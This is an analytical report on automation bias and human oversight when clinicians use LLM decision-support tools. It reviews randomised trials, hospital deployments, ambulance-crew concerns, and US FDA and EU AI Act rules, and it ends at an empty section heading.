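Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. For each one, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers gave half the physicians the original recommendations and planted errors in three of the six given to the other half.

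Three physicians who did not know which group each participating physician was in scored the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

The group with error-free recommendations also did better on final diagnoses, earning 90.5% of the possible points, compared with 76.1% for the other group. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the most accurate diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and an incorrect one none.

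The averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because only three of the six vignettes contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted drop on the vignettes with errors was about 23 points, twice the overall drop of 11.6. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

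However, half of the recommendations in that group were wrong, far more than clinicians would get from a good guideline tool. If 3% of a tool's answers were wrong and each lowered the score by 23 points, the average loss would be 0.7 points. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when a physician receives a wrong answer than of how much a tool would worsen care overall. It also could not show whether clinicians check answers less after weeks of correct ones, which seems likely.

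Physicians in the trial were still easy to mislead after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether it helps.

### Trust in computers or bad information

In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or from a colleague can also mislead a physician. The trial cannot rule out this explanation because all the planted errors came from ChatGPT.

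A comparison group that received the same flawed text labelled as a colleague's opinion would help to separate the two explanations. The full design needs four groups, with correct and flawed versions under each label. The part of the effect due to trust in computers would then be

(drop with the ChatGPT label) − (drop with the colleague label)

If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, the difference would be zero and the objection would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points under the ChatGPT label and 5 under the colleague label, 9 of the 14 points would be due to the belief that a computer had written the advice. The trial also didn't test whether physicians given partly wrong ChatGPT advice do worse than physicians given none, which would require a fifth group with no advice.

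The objection is a good reason not to treat the 14 points as a measure of automation bias. It is less reassuring for a hospital, because a misled doctor can harm the patient whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Warning doctors about computers might help if they trust computers too readily, but if any plausible error misleads them, a hospital would do better to reduce the errors or make the source easier to check.

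How much physicians defer to a model also depends on when they see its output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people who saw an LLM's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to go along with it. The researchers had expected the effect to be weaker in experienced clinicians than in laypeople, but physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw explanations first. A department could ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. That would work less well for a guideline tool, because someone looking up an unfamiliar dose usually has no answer of their own to commit to.

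### Accuracy figures and coloured signals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to make physicians more careful, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups evaluated six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour next to each recommendation.

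The group with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be very small. Everyone in the second trial received flawed recommendations, so there was no error-free group to compare with, and the physicians and the version of ChatGPT were different from those in the first trial. The results therefore don't show that the signals recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

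Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registered plan, describes how the signal would be set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software would average the ratings. The signal would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Only Claude and Gemini were independent of the model that wrote the recommendations.

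Averaging the models' ratings can hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 80%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 97% and the third detects the error and rates it at 50%, the average is 81% and the signal is orange, the same as for a correct recommendation that all three rate at 95%. The signal would turn red only if the third rating fell below 46%, bringing the average below 80%. A physician would learn more from seeing that one model gave a much lower rating, and why.

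The three models could also give a green signal to an outdated recommendation that they all learned in training, which would make the physician less likely to check it. They could equally give a red signal to a correct answer based on a hospital's own protocol, because their training data included only the national dose. Supplying the protocol to the rating models would reduce this problem, but only if the search had found the right one.

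The trial may also have made the signal look more reliable than it would be on a ward. The researchers planted the errors, and a model can probably spot a planted error more easily than one it would make itself. GPT-5.1 may be lenient with its own mistakes, given that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers in Feng and colleagues' study. The models also generate the confidence ratings, so a rating of 90% does not show that nine in ten such recommendations are correct unless someone has checked the ratings against the outcomes.

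Finally, the physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so a department that used only one would not know how much of the benefit to expect.

### What the written cases leave out

Both of Qazi's trials tested diagnosis without the time pressure of an emergency. Physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, and the facts were provided. A clinician using a guideline tool is also more likely to ask about treatment than diagnosis.

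An earlier trial did test treatment decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to answer questions about five cases, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Better Together* that those with GPT-4 made better decisions but spent more time on each case. The extra thought may well have been part of the benefit, and physicians in an ambulance or a resuscitation room might not have time for it.

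Simulations come closer to emergency work. Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* describes a study of DecAide, a display for teams treating injured children. Researchers at Drexel University gave 35 emergency care providers 12 scripted scenarios. The display showed key patient data alone, an AI synthesis of that data, or the synthesis plus a treatment recommendation. Providers made the most accurate decisions when they saw the recommendation. The result is encouraging for correct advice, but it does not show how often providers would have caught a wrong recommendation.

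Workload may matter as much as accuracy, because a tool that improved decisions could still do harm overall if it took a paramedic's attention away from the patient. Lu, Tang and Tsai (2026), in *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress*, studied workload and stress in a randomised crossover trial on sorting possible stroke patients before they reach hospital. In a crossover trial, the same people work under each condition, so differences between individuals matter less.

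No published trial seems to have given clinicians wrong guideline summaries during a timed emergency simulation. Researchers could adapt the checklist trials by having teams manage simulated crises with a tool that sometimes omits a step or gives the wrong dose. Half the teams could have two minutes to act and the other half ten. Researchers would measure whether teams followed the tool's errors, rather than whether they later said they trusted it.

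The effect of time pressure is hard to predict. A rushed doctor may accept an answer without opening its source, which would increase the harm from errors, or may not consult the tool at all.

### An emergency department where use fell

Declining use was the main problem in a test of SHAKED, a multi-LLM system at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (ynetnews, 2026) says SHAKED analyses the data of every patient in the emergency department and suggests diagnoses and treatments. This goes beyond summarising guidelines, but doctors have to fit either kind of tool into their working day.

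*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August. This was a small early-stage study in two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, gives the main figures:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,138 over four weeks |
| Sampled outputs that experts rated appropriate | 99 of 100 |
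| Adverse events detected | None |
| Use by doctors | Fell from 68% to 30% |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Time taken by specialist consultations | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, possibly by chance |

The rating of 99 out of 100 is good, but with a sample this small, the true rate of inappropriate outputs could be nearly 5%. Four weeks is also a short time to detect rare harm, especially when doctors are using the system less and less.

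Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. For a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the odds are 0.68/0.32, or 2.1. After four hours they fall to 2.1 × 0.72⁴, or 0.57, which is a 36% chance. After eight hours, the chance is 13%. This assumes the effect is the same in every hour, which may not be true.

Yesil blames tiredness and the extra work of using the software. This plausibly explains the decline within a shift, though doctors near the end of a shift may also have had fewer new patients to assess. It does not explain why use fell from one week to the next, unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases SHAKED was useful for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so at least some of them seem to have chosen when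 to use it.

In July 2026, according to ynetnews, SHAKED's developers said that it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The study found no difference in length of stay and a much smaller, uncertain change in consultation times. The developers' claims could still be true, since the measures and periods differ. But a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system should give more weight to the study because it had a comparison unit.

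Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, worries about the doctors who keep using it. In *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("People make more mistakes"; Shahaf, 2026), an article the news site ynet published in partnership with the hospital, Shelly compares their likely loss of skill to what navigation apps have done to drivers. Shelly's solution is to deliberately leave a gap in the system's reasoning so that the doctor has to complete one step of the decision. This might keep doctors thinking, but it would also add work to a tool that many of them had stopped opening. A deliberately incomplete answer would be dangerous for a crew with two minutes to find a dose.

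### Advice that appears without asking

Clinicians don't have to open software that runs automatically. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, built AI Consult into its electronic records. As a clinician types, GPT-4o reviews the notes and gives guidance on diagnosis and treatment. It is instructed to follow Kenyan national guidelines.

In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the network, clinicians with an almost identical tool kept better records and followed clinical standards more closely, which the study linked to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients also did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial was cluster-randomised,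 so all of an officer's patients were in the same group. Assigning patients individually would have meant switching the tool on and off for each officer, who might then have applied its advice to patients in the group without it.

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer matters because the groups were spread unevenly. For example, one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

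The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so any benefit is probably small. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

Expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Those ratings are weaker evidence than the patients' outcomes, because an officer could add a suggestion from AI Consult to the notes without changing the patient's treatment.

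Reviewers assessed 1,000 red alerts, which AI Consult gives when it flags something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They rated 91.8% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if these include all 195 cases in which officers followed the advice fully, they also include at least 521 of the 805 cases in which officers followed it partly or not at all.

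Officers in this trial failed to act on good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, the opposite of the problem in Qazi's first trial. The two results are compatible because most of AI Consult's advice was sound, leaving little bad advice to accept, and because the timing differed. A red alert contradicts something the officer has already written, while Qazi's physicians could read ChatGPT's suggestion before deciding. Medical Economics describes a well-documented tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithms even after being told that they are more accurate. A department could therefore have both problems with the same tool, depending on when the advice appears.

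The trial provides little direct evidence about emergencies. It excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026. A newer one would probably give better advice, but the advice would still help only if staff followed it.

### What ambulance staff want

Accuracy tests do not cover some of the reasons ambulance crews have to be cautious about AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that ambulance staff raised concerns about legal and privacy issues, technical reliability, sensitivity to context, professional autonomy and disruption to their work. The paper *Promise and Caution* maps where AI could support decisions in emergency medical services, according to Pace University's *Seidenberg Professor and Pace Student Researchers Earn Top Honor* (2026).

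Hou and colleagues connect these concerns to how crews coordinate. Knowledge of a patient is divided among the crew members, the dispatcher and the hospital, who have to keep one another informed. A guideline tool on one paramedic's phone could interfere with this. If the paramedic reads the answer silently, a colleague who has just measured a low blood pressure cannot point out that it changes the advice. Reading the answer aloud, as some teams do with checklists, would let the others catch such an error.

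A summary can also be faithful to the protocol but impossible to follow in the circumstances. The protocol may call for a step that needs two people while one crew member is driving, or for a drug that the crew has used up. Staff who get such answers a few times may reasonably stop asking, especially if they have to remove their gloves to type.

### Chatbots without approval

Clinicians who have no approved tool, or dislike the one they have, can use a general chatbot on their own phones. In June 2026 Israel's health ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers connected to government hospital networks, mainly because of the threat of cyberattacks. Hadar (2026) found in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools, but doctors warn the risks are only shifting* that doctors could switch to personal devices. One hospital physician carried a laptop everywhere because the hospital blocked so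 many sites, and used chatbots on it for presentations and grant applications but not for diagnosis.

Shelly told Hadar that the block had almost no effect on doctors who wanted to use chatbots, and moved the most sensitive clinical use to where the hospital could not see it. Shelly has an interest in the question, having developed a system that hospitals could offer instead, but the argument is sound. If a doctor follows a wrong dose from a chatbot on a private phone, the hospital has no record of the question or the answer, so it may never learn what caused the error. Patient details can also leave the hospital unnoticed.

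Ambulance services face the same problem. Lawrence (2026) warns them in *From smart glasses to smart policies* about "shadow AI", technology that staff use without their employer's knowledge. Neither article establishes how common this is at the bedside, and Shelly believes doctors mostly use LLMs for work related to medicine rather than for treating patients. Surveys may underestimate such use, since staff have reason not to admit breaking the rules.

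A ban also doesn't remove the need that leads people to use a chatbot. A paramedic who cannot find the right page of a protocol will still need the dose, and a general chatbot will usually give one without access to the local protocol.

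## What human oversight has to include

The clinician about to give the drug is usually the last person who can stop an error, whether the dose comes from an approved tool or from a chatbot on a private phone. That clinician needs time to check the answer, the source passage in view, enough knowledge to judge whether the passage fits the patient, and the authority to disregard the answer. If any of these is missing, the check will probably fail.

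Without the source passage, a reader can judge only whether an answer sounds right, and an answer that lacks a warning usually still sounds right. The reader also needs enough knowledge to notice that a passage about cardiac arrest does not apply to an allergic reaction. A paramedic looking up an unfamiliar drug may know too little to question the dose, but can still compare the patient's age and problem with the heading of the passage. General training in how LLMs fail is not enough, since wrong advice still misled physicians in Qazi's first trial who had received 20 hours of such training. The authority to reject an answer depends on colleagues as well as on the rules, because a junior doctor who has to justify every rejection in writing will not reject answers often.

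Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once someone is checking. A department can test whether its oversight works by estimating how many errors its staff catch.

### How many errors remain

Let p be the share of answers that are unsafe and d the share of those that clinicians catch. The share that gets through is

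p(1 − d)

The clinicians in the NICE study rated an average of one in 70 of GPT-4.1's answers unsafe. At that rate, a department that asked 100 questions a day would receive about ten unsafe answers a week. If its doctors caught half of them, they would still act on about five, or one in 140 of all answers. To reduce that to one in 1,000 by checking alone, they would have to catch 93% of the unsafe answers.

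The catch rate of one half is an assumption, and the real rate probably depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose four in five unsafe answers are omissions, and clinicians catch 30% of omissions and 90% of other errors. The overall catch rate d is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, and 1 answer in 121 is still unsafe after checking. Catching all the other errors would improve that only to 1 in 125, while catching 60% of omissions would improve it to 1 in 206. A department should therefore design its checks mainly around missing text, which means showing staff the whole recommendation.

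Time pressure also lowers d. If a team with ten seconds to check catches one unsafe answer in ten, 1 in 78 answers is still unsafe, so the check has barely reduced the risk.

A second checker who caught half of what the first missed would reduce the rate from 1 in 140 to 1 in 280. But two people who read the same answer without the source will probably miss the same omission, so the second check may add very little.

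Checking can also lead clinicians to reject safe answers. If they wrongly rejected 5% of safe answers while catching half of the unsafe ones, they would discard about seven safe answers for every unsafe one they caught. This does little harm when they can look up the protocol in a few seconds. But staff who keep finding that the tool was right may stop checking it.

### When checking takes longer than opening the protocol

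The times in this table are illustrative, in seconds, for a question that one page of a protocol answers.

| Step | Clinician knows the page | Clinician does not know the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type the question and wait | 20 | 20 |
| Read the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Read the source passage to check it | 30 | 30 |
| **Total with the tool** | **60** | **60** |
| Find the page by hand | 10 | 90 |
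| Read the same passage | 30 | 30 |
| **Total without the tool** | **40** | **120** |

Asking the model and checking its answer against the protocol takes 20 seconds longer than going straight to the protocol if the clinician knows where to look, but saves a minute if they don't. Both methods include 30 seconds of reading the passage, so a checked answer saves time only if typing the question, waiting and reading the answer take less time than finding the page.

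An unchecked answer takes 30 seconds, which is faster than opening the protocol in both columns. A hurried clinician therefore always has a reason to skip the check, even when opening the protocol would be faster than checking. A tool that displayed the source passage instead of composing an answer would take 50 seconds and remove that temptation, because the clinician would have only the source to read.

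These figures assume that the tool's link opens the right passage. If it opens a whole guideline, the check could take many minutes, and staff would be unlikely to do it in an emergency. A department could time its staff answering its ten or twenty most urgent questions with the tool and with protocols, then put the protocols that are faster on a wall, a card or the first screen of the app.

### Before anyone uses the tool

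A hospital can lower p before it uses the tool in patient care, when there is no time pressure. The measure with the best evidence is keeping only current, approved documents in the document store, because models in Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests did worse with an outdated guideline than with none.

Approval has to include a way to withdraw documents. Each passage should be labelled with its edition, date and the name of whoever approved it, and the software should delete an outdated passage on the day its replacement takes effect. The hospital also needs a record of which editions were in use on which dates. Otherwise it cannot work out months later whether a wrong answer came from an old document or from the model.

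Local testing is worthwhile because results do not transfer well from one set of documents to another, as Ive and colleagues found with embedding search. A useful test would use questions staff have asked, in their own hurried wording, and include some that the stored documents do not answer. If none of 300 answers were unsafe, a department could be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers to such questions is below about 1%.

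Someone also has to be responsible for the tool's results. This should be a named clinician who decides which documents go in, what error rate is acceptable and when to switch the tool off. None of the trials of AI tools described earlier compared departments with and without such a person, so the case for having one rests on accountability. A supplier cannot judge whether a hospital's own vasopressor protocol is up to date, and a committee that meets once a month cannot stop a tool between meetings.

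### During care

The screen should show the source text next to the answer, with its heading and edition. There is little evidence that this helps clinicians catch errors, since the visible citations in Feng and colleagues' comparison may only have increased trust. The source text shown also has to contain the whole recommendation, because a short quotation that supports the dose will not show that the answer omits a contraindication.

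A clinician with little time should check the dose, the age group and the indication (the reason for giving the drug). Handtevy's *The Case Against an AI Chatbot in EMS* explains why the indication matters for ketamine. A typical ambulance service has ketamine protocols for pain, agitation, putting a patient to sleep before inserting a breathing tube, and sometimes severe wheezing, each with its own dose, route and contraindications. A paramedic who asks for "the ketamine dose" could get a dose quoted correctly from the wrong protocol. The software could prevent some of these errors by requiring the patient's age or weight and the indication before it searches.

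Confidence signals like those in Qazi's second trial might help too, though that trial did not involve an emergency's time pressure.

A second person can check by read-back. The paramedic holding the phone reads out the passage, including its heading, and a colleague repeats the drug, dose and route while looking at the ampoule and the patient. The colleague may know something the question left out, such as an allergy a relative has just mentioned. Reading out only the model's answer would be a much weaker check, because any warning missing from the answer would also be missing from the read-back. Qazi's two trials and the trial of AI Consult in Kenya did not include a second reader, so they don't measure how many errors read-back would catch. Read-back also needs a free colleague, and one member of a two-person crew may be driving.

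The last measure is a static protocol that staff can open without the model, and the crisis checklist trials provide much stronger evidence for this measure. Staff need it when the network fails, when the tool finds nothing, and when they cannot check its answer in the time they have. A simple rule would cover all of these cases by requiring staff not to use the generated answer if they have no time to read the source passage. For that rule to work, the protocol has to be on the same device, at most a tap or two away, and staff have to practise opening it.

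### After the patient has gone

A log should record the question, the passages the software retrieved, the answer, the document editions and the model version. Without the passages, nobody can tell a retrieval error from a summarising error. The log should also record whether the user opened the source. That would show how often staff check the source, which surveys may not reveal.

Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. If a tool leaves out a drug that protects the stomach and the patient bleeds a week later, staff may never connect the two. A hospital therefore also needs an audit in which a clinician compares a random sample of the tool's answers with the full guidance.

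A small audit will not reliably detect a change in the error rate. Suppose a department reviews 200 answers a month and the true rate of unsafe answers is 1 in 70. It should find about three unsafe answers a month. If the rate doubles to 1 in 35, it should find about six, but these numbers vary a lot by chance. An alarm set at six or more would miss the doubling in about half of all months, and would go off in about 7% of months when nothing had changed.

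Retesting on a fixed set of questions is a more sensitive way to detect the effect of an update. The department runs the same questions before and after the change and reviews only the answers that differ in substance. It should add questions that test for every error found through audits or incident reports, so that it sees at once if an update brings back an old fault. The department cannot plan these before-and-after tests if the supplier changes the model without notice. A hospital that relied on a tool without public version numbers, such as OpenEvidence, would have to repeat the test on a schedule or require notice of changes in the contract.

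The evidence for logs, audit and retesting in this setting is indirect. The studies described earlier found that the error rate changes with the model, the documents and the search method, which is a good reason to keep measuring it. They did not compare hospitals that kept measuring it with hospitals that stopped.

### Should ambulance crews see only signed text?

Some of these checks would be unnecessary if the tool could display only text that a doctor had already approved. Handtevy, a US company that sells decision support to ambulance services and hospitals, argues in an article that crews should get only such text. Its founder, Peter Antevy, a paediatric emergency physician who also directs ambulance services in Florida, wrote the article. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

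An emergency physician is licensed to practise medicine and consults references to inform a judgement, whereas a US paramedic's protocols define what the paramedic may do. Fort Worth Regional EMS System's *Out-of-Hospital & Mobile Integrated Healthcare Protocols* (2026), for example, authorises staff to practise within them while on duty, and applies to clinicians whom the office of the medical director has credentialed. According to Handtevy, the state medical director signs the protocols in 21 states, which gives them the force of law. When a chatbot rewords such a document, the crew acts on sentences that no medical director has seen. If the patient comes to harm, the supplier can point to terms of service that disclaim responsibility, the director can say they never approved the wording, and the paramedic can say they trusted an app that the employer had chosen.

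Handtevy also objects that the order of a protocol is part of its content. Assessment comes before treatment, contraindications before indications, and the dose last. A child with a broken thigh bone who is still in pain after fentanyl may not need ketamine, and a crew that reads the protocol from the top would reach the alternatives first. A chatbot that returns only the ketamine dose leaves out the steps for deciding whether to give it.

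The objection that a summary skips earlier steps is a good one, but it also applies to some tools that display signed text, because software that extracts one approved sentence skips those steps too. The objection supports showing a whole page or pathway in its original order. Handtevy accepts software that searches for approved protocols and displays the signed content, so the dispute is about what the crew reads, and a language model could still do the searching.

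Two of Handtevy's other arguments are weaker. It cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination. The proof does not give the error rate for a particular task, and crews also misread signed protocols, so the two methods should be compared by how many wrong treatments each leads to. Handtevy also demands randomised trials before any chatbot is used in an ambulance. That is a reasonable standard, but the article cites no trial of Handtevy's own product.

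In the trial it does cite, Blomberg and colleagues tested software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The trial covered more than 169,000 calls, including over a thousand confirmed arrests. The software recognised 85% of the arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, yet dispatchers who received its alerts recognised no more arrests than those who did not. The software issued alerts and wrote no summaries, so the result does not favour signed text over generated text. It suggests that an accurate tool of either kind may make no difference to emergency decisions.

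Generated summaries are most useful when no single protocol covers the patient. A crew treating someone with heart failure, kidney disease and a suspected infection may need parts of three documents, and the one that recommends fluids may not mention heart failure. A model can combine them, whereas with signed pages a paramedic has to do it in a moving vehicle.

Official wording can also be bad, as Jones and colleagues showed by rewriting the NHS instructions for preparing infusions. A medical director's signature confirms that a text is authorised, but is little evidence that a tired reader will understand it. The realistic alternative to a summary is often memory. Handtevy is meant to bring up the right page in two taps, but a crew that is unsure of the diagnosis may not know which page that is, and may act without opening any. An answer that is safe 69 times in 70 could well be better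 than relying on memory.

Handtevy replies that a chatbot adds to the mental effort it is meant to reduce, because the user has to type, wait, read a paragraph and decide whether it applies. Supporters of chatbots could answer that reading a long protocol takes effort too. Settling the dispute would require a trial comparing generated and signed text on the same calls.

When one protocol covers a dose or procedure, the case for using the signed text is much stronger than the case for a summary. The page is usually short, so a summary saves little reading, and leaving out a condition could be fatal. The case for summaries is better when several protocols apply, but the models Xie and Du tested missed most conflicts between recommendations. A combined answer would be safer if it went to a hospital physician advising the crew by radio, who has the licence to depart from a protocol.

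A service could also generate summaries in advance and have the medical director correct and sign them. A service with 82 protocols, the number in Gunawardena and colleagues' data, and ten short answers for each would have 820 answers to review, which would take about 68 hours at five minutes per answer. After that, the director would need to review only the answers affected by a change. Crews would get short, signed answers to the questions they ask, but would still have to call a doctor about unusual combinations of problems.

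### US law: four conditions for avoiding device regulation

In the United States, the amount of time a clinician has can decide whether a tool counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency reads the exemption. What matters is the purpose the software is intended for, and it has to meet all four criteria:

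1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can be about the patient or can be general, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
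4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that answers questions from guidelines will usually meet the first two criteria. It can use a blood pressure that a nurse types in, because the FDA does not generally treat a single measurement as a pattern. A tool that interpreted the heart tracing itself would not meet both criteria.

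Commentators disagree about the third criterion. In 2022, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) argues that the version of the guidance dated 6 January 2026 changed this, so that software with a single recommendation can fall outside the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) argues that such software still fails the criterion, and that the FDA has merely chosen not to enforce the rules against it.

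The FDA replaced that version on 29 January, and the current text supports Gonzalez and Newberger. It still states that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but adds that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The difference matters to a hospital because, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, the FDA can withdraw this leniency if it sees the need. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* adds that a tool that shows one option when several are appropriate gets no leniency.

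The fourth criterion is the obstacle for emergency software. The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. An earlier revision in January dropped urgency from the list of conditions under the third criterion, and the correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages. Hardian Health explains that the exclusion of urgent tools has only moved to the fourth criterion, although some readers concluded that they could now escape regulation. Software that fails the fourth criterion also cannot benefit from the leniency on single recommendations, which requires meeting all the other criteria.

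The FDA's examples roughly show which software it would oversee. Software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines for influenza can qualify for exemption. Software that detects possible sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a device, and so is software that uses a stroke algorithm to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major centre. The FDA can be lenient with software that recommends a care pathway for long-standing back pain, but not for back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. The guidance sets no limit in minutes or hours for what counts as urgent. In one example, the FDA would oversee software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, and by that standard even the six-hour limit for antibiotics in low-risk sepsis might be urgent.

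A protocol assistant that tells a crew which dose to give this child now would therefore probably be a device. It would still be allowed, but its maker would have to meet the device rules, which can include review before sale. The status of general search tools is less clear. Hardian Health points out that OpenEvidence users can enter a question about a specific patient and get a single diagnosis, and that the guidance does not settle whether such products are devices.

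The FDA bases its position partly on automation bias. It warns that people may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and that urgency makes this worse by leaving no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 article from an aerospace conference, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the evidence is fair. Qazi's trials are newer and concern LLMs, but they did not vary the time available. The FDA's conclusion still holds, because a team with 30 seconds cannot complete a check that takes 60, however sceptical its members are.

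The FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion are a useful specification even for non-urgent software. They include identifying guidelines with their date or version, telling the user about missing patient data, and putting the information that matters most to the decision first.

### The EU's oversight rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of these systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,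 authority and support.

These requirements cover knowledge and authority well but do not mention time. However, a maker has to suit its oversight measures to the context of use, which for an ambulance ought to include how fast a crew must act. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a result separately in one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, but it has no equivalent requirement for a drug dose.

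*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover a requirement such as effective oversight, which depends partly on whether staff stay aware of their tendency to rely on the output. A hospital could gather better evidence by planting known errors in a training exercise and measuring how often staff detect them.

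Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it performs no clinical assessment. A system that only presents existing facts in a structured way, such as casualties' locations and body temperatures, can fall outside the high-risk rules. By that reasoning, a tool that displays the triage guideline would probably be exempt, while one that reads a nurse's note and assigns a category, like the Hong Kong system, would be covered. A tool can also be high-risk because it is a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that this applies to products of listed types that an outside body must assess before sale.

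None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national bodies needed for assessment were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses, which include emergency triage, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The rules for medical devices and other regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

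The medical device duties may change again before the rules apply, because the European Union regulation allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Once the rules apply, hospitals will also have duties after launch. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that an organisation must monitor a high-risk system, stop using it and notify the authorities if it may endanger health, and report serious incidents.

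### England's clinical safety standards

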